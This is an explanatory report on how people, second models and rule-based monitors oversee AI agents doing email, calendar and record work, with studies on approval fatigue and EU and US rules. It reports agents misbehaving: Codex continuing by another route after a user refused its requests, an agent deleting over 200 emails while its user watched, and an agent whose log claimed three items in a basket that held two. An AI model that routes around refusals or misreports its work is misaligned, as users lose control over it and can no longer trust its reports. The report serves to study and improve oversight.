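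Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate is consistent with that but does not establish it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which are wrong, and the user rejects 30. Those 30 could include all ten errors or none. A log of clicks would not show which, because it does not record which requests were wrong.

A comparison within the same product gives better evidence. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole piece of work, but only 3% of individual requests. People evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge. Part of the gap must come from the content, though, since a plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way to ask for a revision.

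Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in which an automated reviewer approved the actions. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't estimate how often agents cause harm overall.

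### From approving to interrupting

Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

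Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and in a similar finding by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work. But many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 17% of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections.

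Interrupting an agent works for a programmer who watches it edit files for ten minutes and can restore the old version, but it works badly for email because an agent can send a message faster than anyone can read it. Yue was watching and knew at once that something was wrong, but still lost more than 200 emails.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. At the clinic, a receptionist might refuse to let the agent email a patient's test results, and the agent might then put them in a calendar invitation. The refusal has to cover disclosing the results, not just emailing them.

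### How far programming resembles office work

Several of these failures can also occur outside programming. Compaction can remove an instruction about a mailbox as easily as one about code, and a tool can misreport a booking as easily as a saved file. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported in June that knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than five million weekly users, and that their number was growing over three times as fast as that of developers.

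The figures themselves apply less well to email. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, which is partly why 31% of the damage in the 290 reports was easy to repair. A sent email can't be undone that way. Anthropic used a language model to classify agents' actions one at a time and reported that only 0.8% were irreversible, with an email to a customer as its example. But almost half of the actions it sampled were software work. For an agent whose main job is to answer the clinic's email, the irreversible share would be many times higher.

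Approval requests also differ. A receptionist can read "Move Anna Larsen to Tuesday 6 April, 10:00" far more easily than a programmer can read a long command, and would probably see fewer requests in a day, both of which should reduce fatigue. But the programmer can often run the code to see whether it works, while a booking for the wrong Anna Larsen looks normal. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a task on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been somebody else's.

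In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. This suggests that many people who know these tools well consider a mailbox riskier than a folder of code. It does not predict what office workers will accept, because a programmer can do without an agent that reads email, while an assistant for a reception inbox is useless without that access.

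In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, although it states on the same page that its safety data are specifically for Claude Code.

### Errors nobody counts

These reports, like the regulators' counts of misdirected email, cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows the total number of actions. Of the 290 reports, 97 are about Claude Code and 28 are about Copilot, but this does not necessarily mean that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have more users, or its users may be more willing to report faults publicly.

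Press coverage is also selective. The deletion of Yue's emails became international news because her job is to make AI systems behave as intended, and the same problem would probably not have reached the press if it had happened to an accountant. A speaker at an industry conference, quoted in Fortune (2026), exaggerated the loss by saying that the agent had deleted "her entire inbox". Public incident databases often rely on such coverage. The text of *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts articles and database entries may therefore count one event several times.

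The largest gap in these reports is errors that nobody notices. The London patient's false record came to light because he was healthy and a nurse happened to ask. If he had had diabetes and the summary had only got a dose wrong, the screening invitation would have seemed normal.

Companies also choose which data to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both released their figures on human approval while promoting automated reviewers as a replacement for it. The figures may still be accurate, but a company promoting a replacement has less reason to publish data showing that its customers' approvals work well.

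An organization can fill part of this gap by logging every action the agent proposes, whether somebody approved it, and whether anybody later corrected it. If the clinic approved 2,000 bookings in a month and staff later corrected 40 of them, at least 2% of the approved bookings were wrong. As with misdirected email, only checking a random sample would reveal the errors that nobody had noticed.

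## Experiments on who catches an AI's errors

Approval logs don't show which approved actions were wrong. Experimenters therefore check the AI's output for errors before giving it to reviewers. They can then measure the share of errors that reviewers catch and count the correct actions that reviewers reject.

### What an approval request needs to show

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an AI agent's proposed actions. The actions involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Each volunteer judged six good requests and six bad ones, making 960 decisions in all.

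A request was bad if it broke a restriction in the user's original instruction. In one case, the user wanted an outside auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient, but the file contained the raw invoice rows.

Twenty people used each of four versions of the approval request. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and a more detailed version added the exact file and recipient. The log version also showed the user's instruction and everything the agent had done so far, in time order. The consequence version gave the same facts as the log version but combined the relevant ones in a statement above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and approval would send it to the auditor. Reviewers still had to decide whether sending it would break the restriction.

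| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Reviewers caught 45.0% of bad requests with the short description and 75.8% with the consequence statement. They became slightly more suspicious of all requests, but rejections of good ones rose by only 6 percentage points, compared with 31 for bad ones.

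Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is uncertain, because each version had only 20 people. After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence statement reduced bad approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The statement did not reduce approvals of bad requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 of these with each version.

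Reviewers who saw only the short description could not have caught most of the bad requests by being more careful, because two-thirds of them looked fine on their own and could be recognized only by knowing what the agent had done earlier. Similarly, "Move Anna Larsen to Friday 4 June, 10:00" looks sensible unless the same screen shows her email, which has the date "Tuesday 06/04/2027". Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log together, so their results can't show how much the instruction would have helped by itself.

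### Drafts that look finished

Unlike the volunteers, doctors have expertise in the work and something to lose, but they also miss errors in text that an AI has drafted for them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from invented patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it.

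According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal with an error adequately. That is a catch rate of only 25–35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply containing an error.

This looks like automation bias. A reader given a finished, fluent reply is tempted to polish it rather than work out what the answer should be. But every physician received the drafts, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from hurry or gaps in knowledge. Some physicians might have made the same mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

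People do much better at correcting some other kinds of AI draft. *For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into written notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that clinicians checking notes of their own consultations remember what the patient said. Speech recognition errors also tend to produce odd sentences, which are easier to spot than wrong advice in a well-written reply.

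In one simulation that the review covers, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note. Omissions were especially hard to find, because the clinician has to think of something that isn't on the page. A receptionist checking a record that an agent has filled in would likewise find a missing allergy harder to notice than a misspelled one.

Checking can still be quicker than doing the work from scratch. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini*, cite a study in which AI models extracted data from research papers and people then verified the results. The checked data were 91% accurate, and the time needed fell by a median of 41 minutes per paper. But without the models' accuracy before the check, we can't calculate how many errors the people caught.

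### Habit and rare errors

Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may click yes without judging the next one, which psychologists call habituation. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, *Trained to accept?*, as evidence that people habitually accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. If so, an approval request for an irreversible action should look different from routine ones.

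Participants in the approval study had little time to become habituated, because each session had only 12 requests in 20 minutes. Someone who has used the same prompt for months, like the programmers who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful, would probably catch a smaller share of errors.

Half of the requests in the approval study were bad, which is also far from normal. A reviewer who expects half the requests to be wrong will look for faults, while a receptionist who has seen 200 correct bookings in a row will expect the next one to be correct.

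Rarity also makes a rejection less likely to be justified. Suppose the clinic's agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are bad, and reviewers perform as they did in the study. With the short description, they would stop 45 bad requests and reject 825 good ones. With the consequence statement, they would stop 76 bad requests and reject about 1,400 good ones. Either way, about 5% of rejections would be justified, compared with 84% in the experiment.

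A receptionist who finds that nearly all her objections are mistaken will object less often, which will reduce false rejections but let more errors through. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are rare, and they call for experiments that vary how common such requests are. Biro's physicians, who reviewed drafts of which 22% contained errors, caught a smaller share than the volunteers did, but the tasks were too different for this to be evidence that rarity had an effect.

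An organization can measure the effect on its own staff by adding test requests with known errors to the queue. If the receptionist catches six of ten planted errors, her catch rate is roughly 60%, although an estimate from ten cases is very uncertain. Planting errors also makes errors more frequent, which may keep her alert. The software must block any test request she approves so that none reaches a patient.

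### Faster checks and false confidence

Better displays can save time without helping people find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge answers from an agent that searches the web. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The standard display showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The new display added a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions, both linked to the evidence.

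When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgements correct) to 77.1% (37 of 48).

That small gain of two correct judgements came from people accepting more right answers with the new display than with the standard one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught no more errors, recognizing 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display.

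When people accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident in it with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the standard one. There were only 11 missed errors per display, so the true difference could be close to zero. If the difference is real, it matters because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again.

The green ticks on the checklist may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, the facts came from a record of what the agent had done. An agent that misreads an email and then fills in its own checklist will repeat the misreading.

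Reviewers may also miss an error because the agent's process looks reasonable. People who missed errors in an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often gave this explanation. Reviewers recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw requirements and assumptions, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. At the clinic, "searched for patient, checked calendar, moved appointment" would look reasonable even if the agent had picked the wrong Anna Larsen.

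### Two models as double entry

Two AI models can replace the two clerks in double entry, with a person settling the differences between their entries. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 for two models to extract 384 fields each, or less than one cent per field for both models together.

An early test used GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two models from 2024, to extract data from medical papers. Gong and colleagues report that the values on which the models agreed were 94% accurate and that invented values fell from about 2.5% to 0.25%, a clear improvement on either model alone. But if people had checked only the disagreements, 6% of the values they skipped would have been wrong.

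How well the method works depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose the first model gets a value wrong, and let *s* be the chance that the second model gives the same wrong value. The comparison misses the error only when the two values match, so its catch rate is 1 − *s*. If each model is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, *s* can't exceed 5%, and the comparison catches at least 95% of errors. If both models tend to get the same values wrong, *s* can be far higher.

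Vivekanantha and colleagues provide newer figures, from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models extracted 48 fields from each of eight papers on knee surgery, and a doctor marked the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields. GPT-5.2 got 56 fields wrong or incomplete, and these show what a comparison with Gemini would have caught:

- In 13 fields, Gemini's answer was in a different category, so the comparison would have revealed the problem.
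- In 28 fields, both answers were incomplete, and nearly all of these pairs matched.
- In 15 fields, both answers were wrong. The paper does not report whether the wrong values were the same.

The catch rate was therefore between a quarter and a half, well below the 69–88% for double entry by people in the Japanese transplant registry, though typing from forms is a simpler job. The comparison would also have wrongly flagged 13 (4%) of the 328 fields that GPT-5.2 got right.

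Neither model was fully correct in 45 fields, compared with the eight or nine or so expected if their errors had been unrelated. Some of the overlap comes from strict marking, since an answer that gave a count without its percentage was marked only partly correct. One paper also accounts for 11 of the 28 fields in which both answers were incomplete. The study's abstract reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but its table adds up to 88.3%.

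Instead, a person can make one entry and a model the other. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4% agreement between the model and human reviewers, which would leave about 8% of fields for someone to resolve. A person and a model may also share fewer errors than two models do, but the agreement rate alone can't show that.

Errors also arise when people settle the differences. In *QuanReview* (2026), reviewers compared human and AI descriptions of quantities in documents, without being told which was which. Five of them reviewed the same ten documents and agreed on which pairs to flag no more often than chance. Categories such as the type of event need judgement, but if two models give different dates for Anna Larsen's appointment, the receptionist can usually find the right one by opening her email.

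### How often models share errors

Larger studies confirm that different models often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a separate comparison of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

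Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they had different makers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer even gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

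These percentages leave out the questions that only one model gets wrong, so they overstate the share of errors that a comparison would miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) defines a measure that includes those questions. Of all the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it counts the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose at least one model is wrong in 100 cases, both are wrong in ten of them, and their wrong answers match in six. Kim's measure gives 60%, but this one gives 6%, and a comparison would flag the other 94 cases.

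Using more models does not necessarily catch more errors, because models often make the same ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means rising and falling together exactly. The typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

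Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so they probably make shared errors look more common than they are in free text, where an appointment could be put on any of 364 wrong days. But the errors that matter are usually the tempting ones, and there may be only one of those. If "06/04" means 6 April, two models that both expect the month first will both read it as 4 June.

One response is to stop a task whenever any model objects instead of waiting for a majority. Gong and colleagues report that, in tests of selecting papers for medical reviews, keeping every paper that any model flagged found more relevant papers but also more irrelevant ones. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) finds that models agree closely on which papers to include but are only weakly accurate, which limits the gain from any way of combining them.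 A second check is more likely to catch a shared misreading if it uses different information. For Anna Larsen's email, a calendar function that checks whether the weekday matches the date will help more than a third model.

### Models and rules as reviewers

A second model can also judge the first one's answer without producing a separate entry. Asking a model to review its own answers helps only slightly. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, this raised the share of error-free background details by 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

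Using a different model as the checker introduces that model's own errors. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Each judge overrated weaker models because it accepted the errors it shared with them, and underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. If a clinic uses a cheap model to check an expensive agent, the checker could therefore block correct bookings.

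A judge that reads the original document has a better chance of catching errors. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) used a model to check records extracted from papers on recycling plastic, alongside a simpler grader with fixed rules. The graders disagreed on 51 records, and people sided with the model on 43 of them. People also checked 49 random records that both graders had accepted, and found all of them valid. The model also raised false alarms. The paper's totals imply that people agreed with only four of the 12 flags from both graders, and many apparent errors were differences in format. Most of the records were correct, so the study gives little evidence of how many serious errors the model would catch.

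Fixed rules worked well when the software had all the relevant information. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that traces which sources each file came from and compares a proposed action with the user's restriction, without calling a language model. It caught 107 of 120 bad actions (89.2%) and wrongly flagged five of 120 good ones, typically in 24 milliseconds. However, it needs the user's restriction in a form it can apply. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 without the comparison to the user's restriction and 51 when part of the agent's record was missing.

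### Is the user the best checker?

None of the experiments below tested a user, a colleague and a second model on the same errors, so their figures can't be used to rank the three. The user seems the obvious choice because she knows what her instruction meant. The figures do show how much a checker's performance depends on the task and on what the checker can see.

| Checker | Errors caught | Correct items rejected | Time per item | Reported by |
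|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, noticing an estimated price | 3 of 6 | – | – | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Second person, approving actions | 45–76% | 8–14% | 16–39 s | Hossain and colleagues |
| Second person, judging web answers | 54% | 0–8% | 221–233 s | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |
| Doctor, editing drafted replies | 25–35% | – | – | epocrates |
| Second model, comparing values | About 25–50% | 4% | About 6 s | Vivekanantha and colleagues |
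| Fixed-rule monitor | 89% | 4% | 0.02 s | Hossain and colleagues |

The first row comes from a study in which 12 people ran the web agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Day ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. No colleague or second model could have known which price a user wanted without asking.

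But ten of the 12 ended up with a wrong answer. In six of the runs, the agent could not find the children's price and used an estimate. Only three of the six users noticed, and none of them found the right figure. They knew what they wanted, but they didn't have the price list in front of them. In another task, a user added side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket and the user believed it, although the basket held only two. The researchers had set these tasks, so people may take more care when spending their own money.

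A user also has trouble catching her own slips. If Anna Larsen types 14 April when she means 13 April, a confirmation for 14 April will match what she remembers writing.

Users can pass on some of their advantage in writing. A reviewer who sees Anna Larsen's email knows most of what she wants, and Hossain's monitor depended heavily on the user's stated restriction. But the reviewer can't learn from the email what she left out or worded ambiguously, such as which day she means by "next Tuesday".

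The patient can't see the clinic's database, though, so she can't know that the agent has also changed the other Anna Larsen's record. The receptionist can see both records and compare the dates of birth. The clinic could therefore ask the patient to confirm the full date and time, and have the receptionist or the software confirm her identity before the agent changes anything.

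## What laws and product rules require

The EU's AI Act and the main data protection and contract rules mostly concern results. They require accurate records, reports of serious data breaches and compensation for some losses, but largely leave organizations to decide who checks what. None of them requires a receptionist to approve an AI agent's routine bookings, so an approval step in an email or calendar assistant is usually the developer's choice.

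### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, an EU regulation from 2024, has a specific rule on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to:

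- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action or set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The strictest rule is for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.

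Oversight must be effective, and nobody can reverse a sent email, so a high-risk system that sends messages may well need a person's approval before it sends them. The provider has to decide whether it does.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another delay if the technical standards are late. Most of the standards are already late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*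 (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. An agent that a clinic buys in 2026 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply.

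### Which office systems are high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment and access to essential services. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so it can't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

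The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies these rules to many kinds of office work:

| What the system does | Class in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books desks and meeting rooms | Not high-risk | It does not affect employment rights |
| Schedules job interviews | Exempt | The task is purely logistical |
| Acknowledges job applications by email | Exempt | It does not affect who gets the job |
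| Warns a worker about a wrong recipient | Not high-risk | Only the worker sees the warning |
| Assigns shifts by punctuality and ratings | High-risk | It evaluates workers and affects their pay |
| Checks eligibility for health screening and invites people | High-risk | It affects access to healthcare |

An ordinary office calendar is therefore outside the high-risk rules, even if its AI agent regularly books the wrong day. The system that warns workers about wrong recipients could fall under those rules if it also sent the warnings to their manager, because it could then count as monitoring staff. So could an AI system that scores receptionists on how many planted errors they catch.

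The clinic's agent is probably not high-risk either. The draft excludes medical appointment scheduling from the rules on emergency services. A separate rule covers systems that evaluate people's eligibility for healthcare for a public authority, but the agent doesn't evaluate eligibility when it moves Anna Larsen's check-up at her request. It would be high-risk if a public clinic let it decide who qualifies for home care or who gets it first. An agent that ranks patients in an emergency department would also be high-risk.

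These examples are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission invited comments on the draft until 23 July 2026, so the final guidelines may differ.

### The exception for narrow procedural tasks

A system whose use is listed in Annex III can still fall outside the high-risk class. *Article 6* in the Commission's online edition exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify by performing only "a narrow procedural task". *Recital 53* in the Act's preamble, on ai-act-law.eu, gives the example of a system that "transforms unstructured data into structured data", which covers turning an email into a database record.

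The draft guidelines limit the exception. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a narrow task, but ranking them or marking some as "less useful" is not. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it evaluates personal aspects such as their health or reliability. The European Commission also assesses a connected agent as a whole. Software that only copies details from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, but not when it is part of an agent that also shortlists candidates. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exception may be narrower than many providers expect.

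The exception depends on a task's role in a decision, not on how often the system gets values wrong. If the CV software leaves out a candidate's forklift licence, a recruiter who searches for that licence will never see her. The software has influenced the outcome, although nobody intended it to. The draft requires no separate risk assessment once a system meets one of the conditions, and it allows for some remaining risk. Work where accuracy is critical can therefore receive the lightest treatment in the Act.

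In one example, the draft exempts a system that summarizes medical reports for officials who decide on healthcare benefits, as long as the officials review the relevant information in the reports. But human review did not stop a similar tool's false diagnosis of diabetes in London, where the AI Act does not apply.

A provider that relies on the exception must record its reasons before selling the system or putting it into use. Under the text in force in May 2026, it must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

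General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. According to the European Commission, an assistant presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Customers can also take on the provider's duties. If the clinic bought a general assistant and set it up to decide who qualifies for public healthcare, it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

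Since 2 August 2026, providers of ordinary assistants have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that help a human representative who delivers the final reply. Anna Larsen must be told that the clinic's agent is an AI if it answers her by itself, but not if a receptionist uses its draft to write back. It is less clear whether a receptionist who only clicks "approve" counts as delivering the reply.

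### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Under Article 5, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organizations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The GDPR sets no acceptable error rate. Which steps are reasonable depends on the purpose of the data, so a clinic should take more care over a patient's allergies than over their preferred appointment time. The clinic has the same duty whether a clerk or an AI agent enters the data.

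A misdirected email containing personal data is generally a personal data breach, because it discloses the data to someone who should not have it. Accidentally losing or altering personal data can also be a breach, for instance if an agent overwrites the wrong patient's record. Giving a patient the wrong appointment date may violate the duty to keep personal data accurate, even though it discloses nothing to anyone else.

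Article 33 of the GDPR requires the clinic to notify the regulator of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The clinic must do this within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible. If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires the clinic to tell the people affected too. The clinic must also keep an internal record of every breach. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notification only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so organizations should check which version is in force.

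The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, compares two email mistakes in its 2021 guidelines on breach notification. In one, somebody sent a list of 15 course participants, including two people's lactose intolerance, to 15 former participants. An internal record was enough. In the other, a public employment office sent jobseekers a file with the names, addresses and social security numbers of more than 60,000 people, and had to notify both the regulator and the people affected. If the clinic's agent sent Anna Larsen's test results to the other Anna Larsen, the clinic would probably have to notify the regulator even though only one patient was affected, because health data are sensitive.

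The 72 hours begin only when the clinic becomes aware of the breach, so an error that nobody notices may never lead to a report, even if its consequences are serious.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. It seldom covers routine clerical work, because the decision must have a legal effect or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Moving a check-up at the patient's request would not normally meet that test, but refusing her treatment could. For decisions that do meet it, having a person click "approve" may not be enough to avoid the article, because European regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have real influence on the decision, including the authority to change it.

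### Mistakes in contracts, and who pays for them

In the United States, section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers some errors in automated transactions. The Act is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form. It applies to business and government transactions that the parties have agreed to carry out electronically.

Suppose an American patient books a paid appointment through a clinic's agent and types 14 April instead of 13 April. She can cancel the effect of her mistake if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also tell the clinic promptly once she notices the mistake, follow any reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. The right applies however much money she would lose. She would lose this right if the agent had shown her the full date and asked her to confirm it,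 although the ordinary law of mistake might still help her.

This rule protects a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's automated system, so it does not help the clinic if its own agent orders 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of 100. The clinic might have a remedy under another part of section 10 if both sides had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, and the clinic followed it but the supplier did not. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the contract and the general law of mistake. A supplier that knew the order was a mistake would usually have a weak case for enforcing it.

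The outcome is less certain if the patient's own AI assistant picks the wrong date. Section 10 refers to an error "made by the individual", which may not include an error by her software. The same Act allows two automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms, so she could be bound by a booking she never saw.

The EU's E-Commerce Directive also requires online sellers to let consumers find and correct input errors before they place an order. This duty does not cover contracts made entirely through individual emails, and a patient might well deal with the clinic's agent that way.

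An organization is generally responsible for what its agent tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule appeared elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why the passenger should have known which part of the site to trust. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

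The decision does not bind other courts or make an organization liable for every wrong message. The passenger had relied on the advice and could show what it cost him. A patient given the wrong appointment date might similarly claim for a wasted train fare, but not if the clinic corrected the date before she travelled. If the clinic had to pay, it might try to recover its costs from the developer, depending on their contract.

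In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive will also let people claim compensation directly from the makers of defective software put on the market after 9 December 2026. They will be able to claim for injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not for purely financial losses such as a wasted fare.

### When assistants ask first

Under the main developers' published rules, whether an AI agent must ask the user before acting has mostly depended on the type of action. When OpenAI launched Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, it said the agent would ask before significant actions such as placing an order or sending an email. In August 2025, Anthropic said its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, would ask before publishing content, making purchases or sharing personal data. Google said in November 2025 that Gemini Agent would ask before critical actions such as making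 purchases and sending messages.

These descriptions date from the products' launches, and the rules can change quickly, as they did when Anthropic made automated review the default in most Claude apps. The descriptions are also vague about clerical work. All three mention purchases or orders, but none mentions moving an appointment or deleting a record. The words "significant" and "critical" may cover both actions, but a clinic would have to test this before relying on it.

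OpenAI reported that in its tests, Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases in which it should have. Operator has since been replaced, so the figure may not hold for current assistants. It also doesn't measure whether the person noticed a mistake when asked. If reviewers caught 45% of bad requests, as they did with the short description in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the two steps together would stop about 41% of bad actions (0.92 × 0.45). This assumes that the agent asks about bad actions as often as good ones.

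Amazon's cloud business publishes a scheme that uses stakes and reversibility instead. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* is advice for companies that build agents, and it sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent acts alone |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent acts and the operator is made aware |
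| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | A person must agree first |

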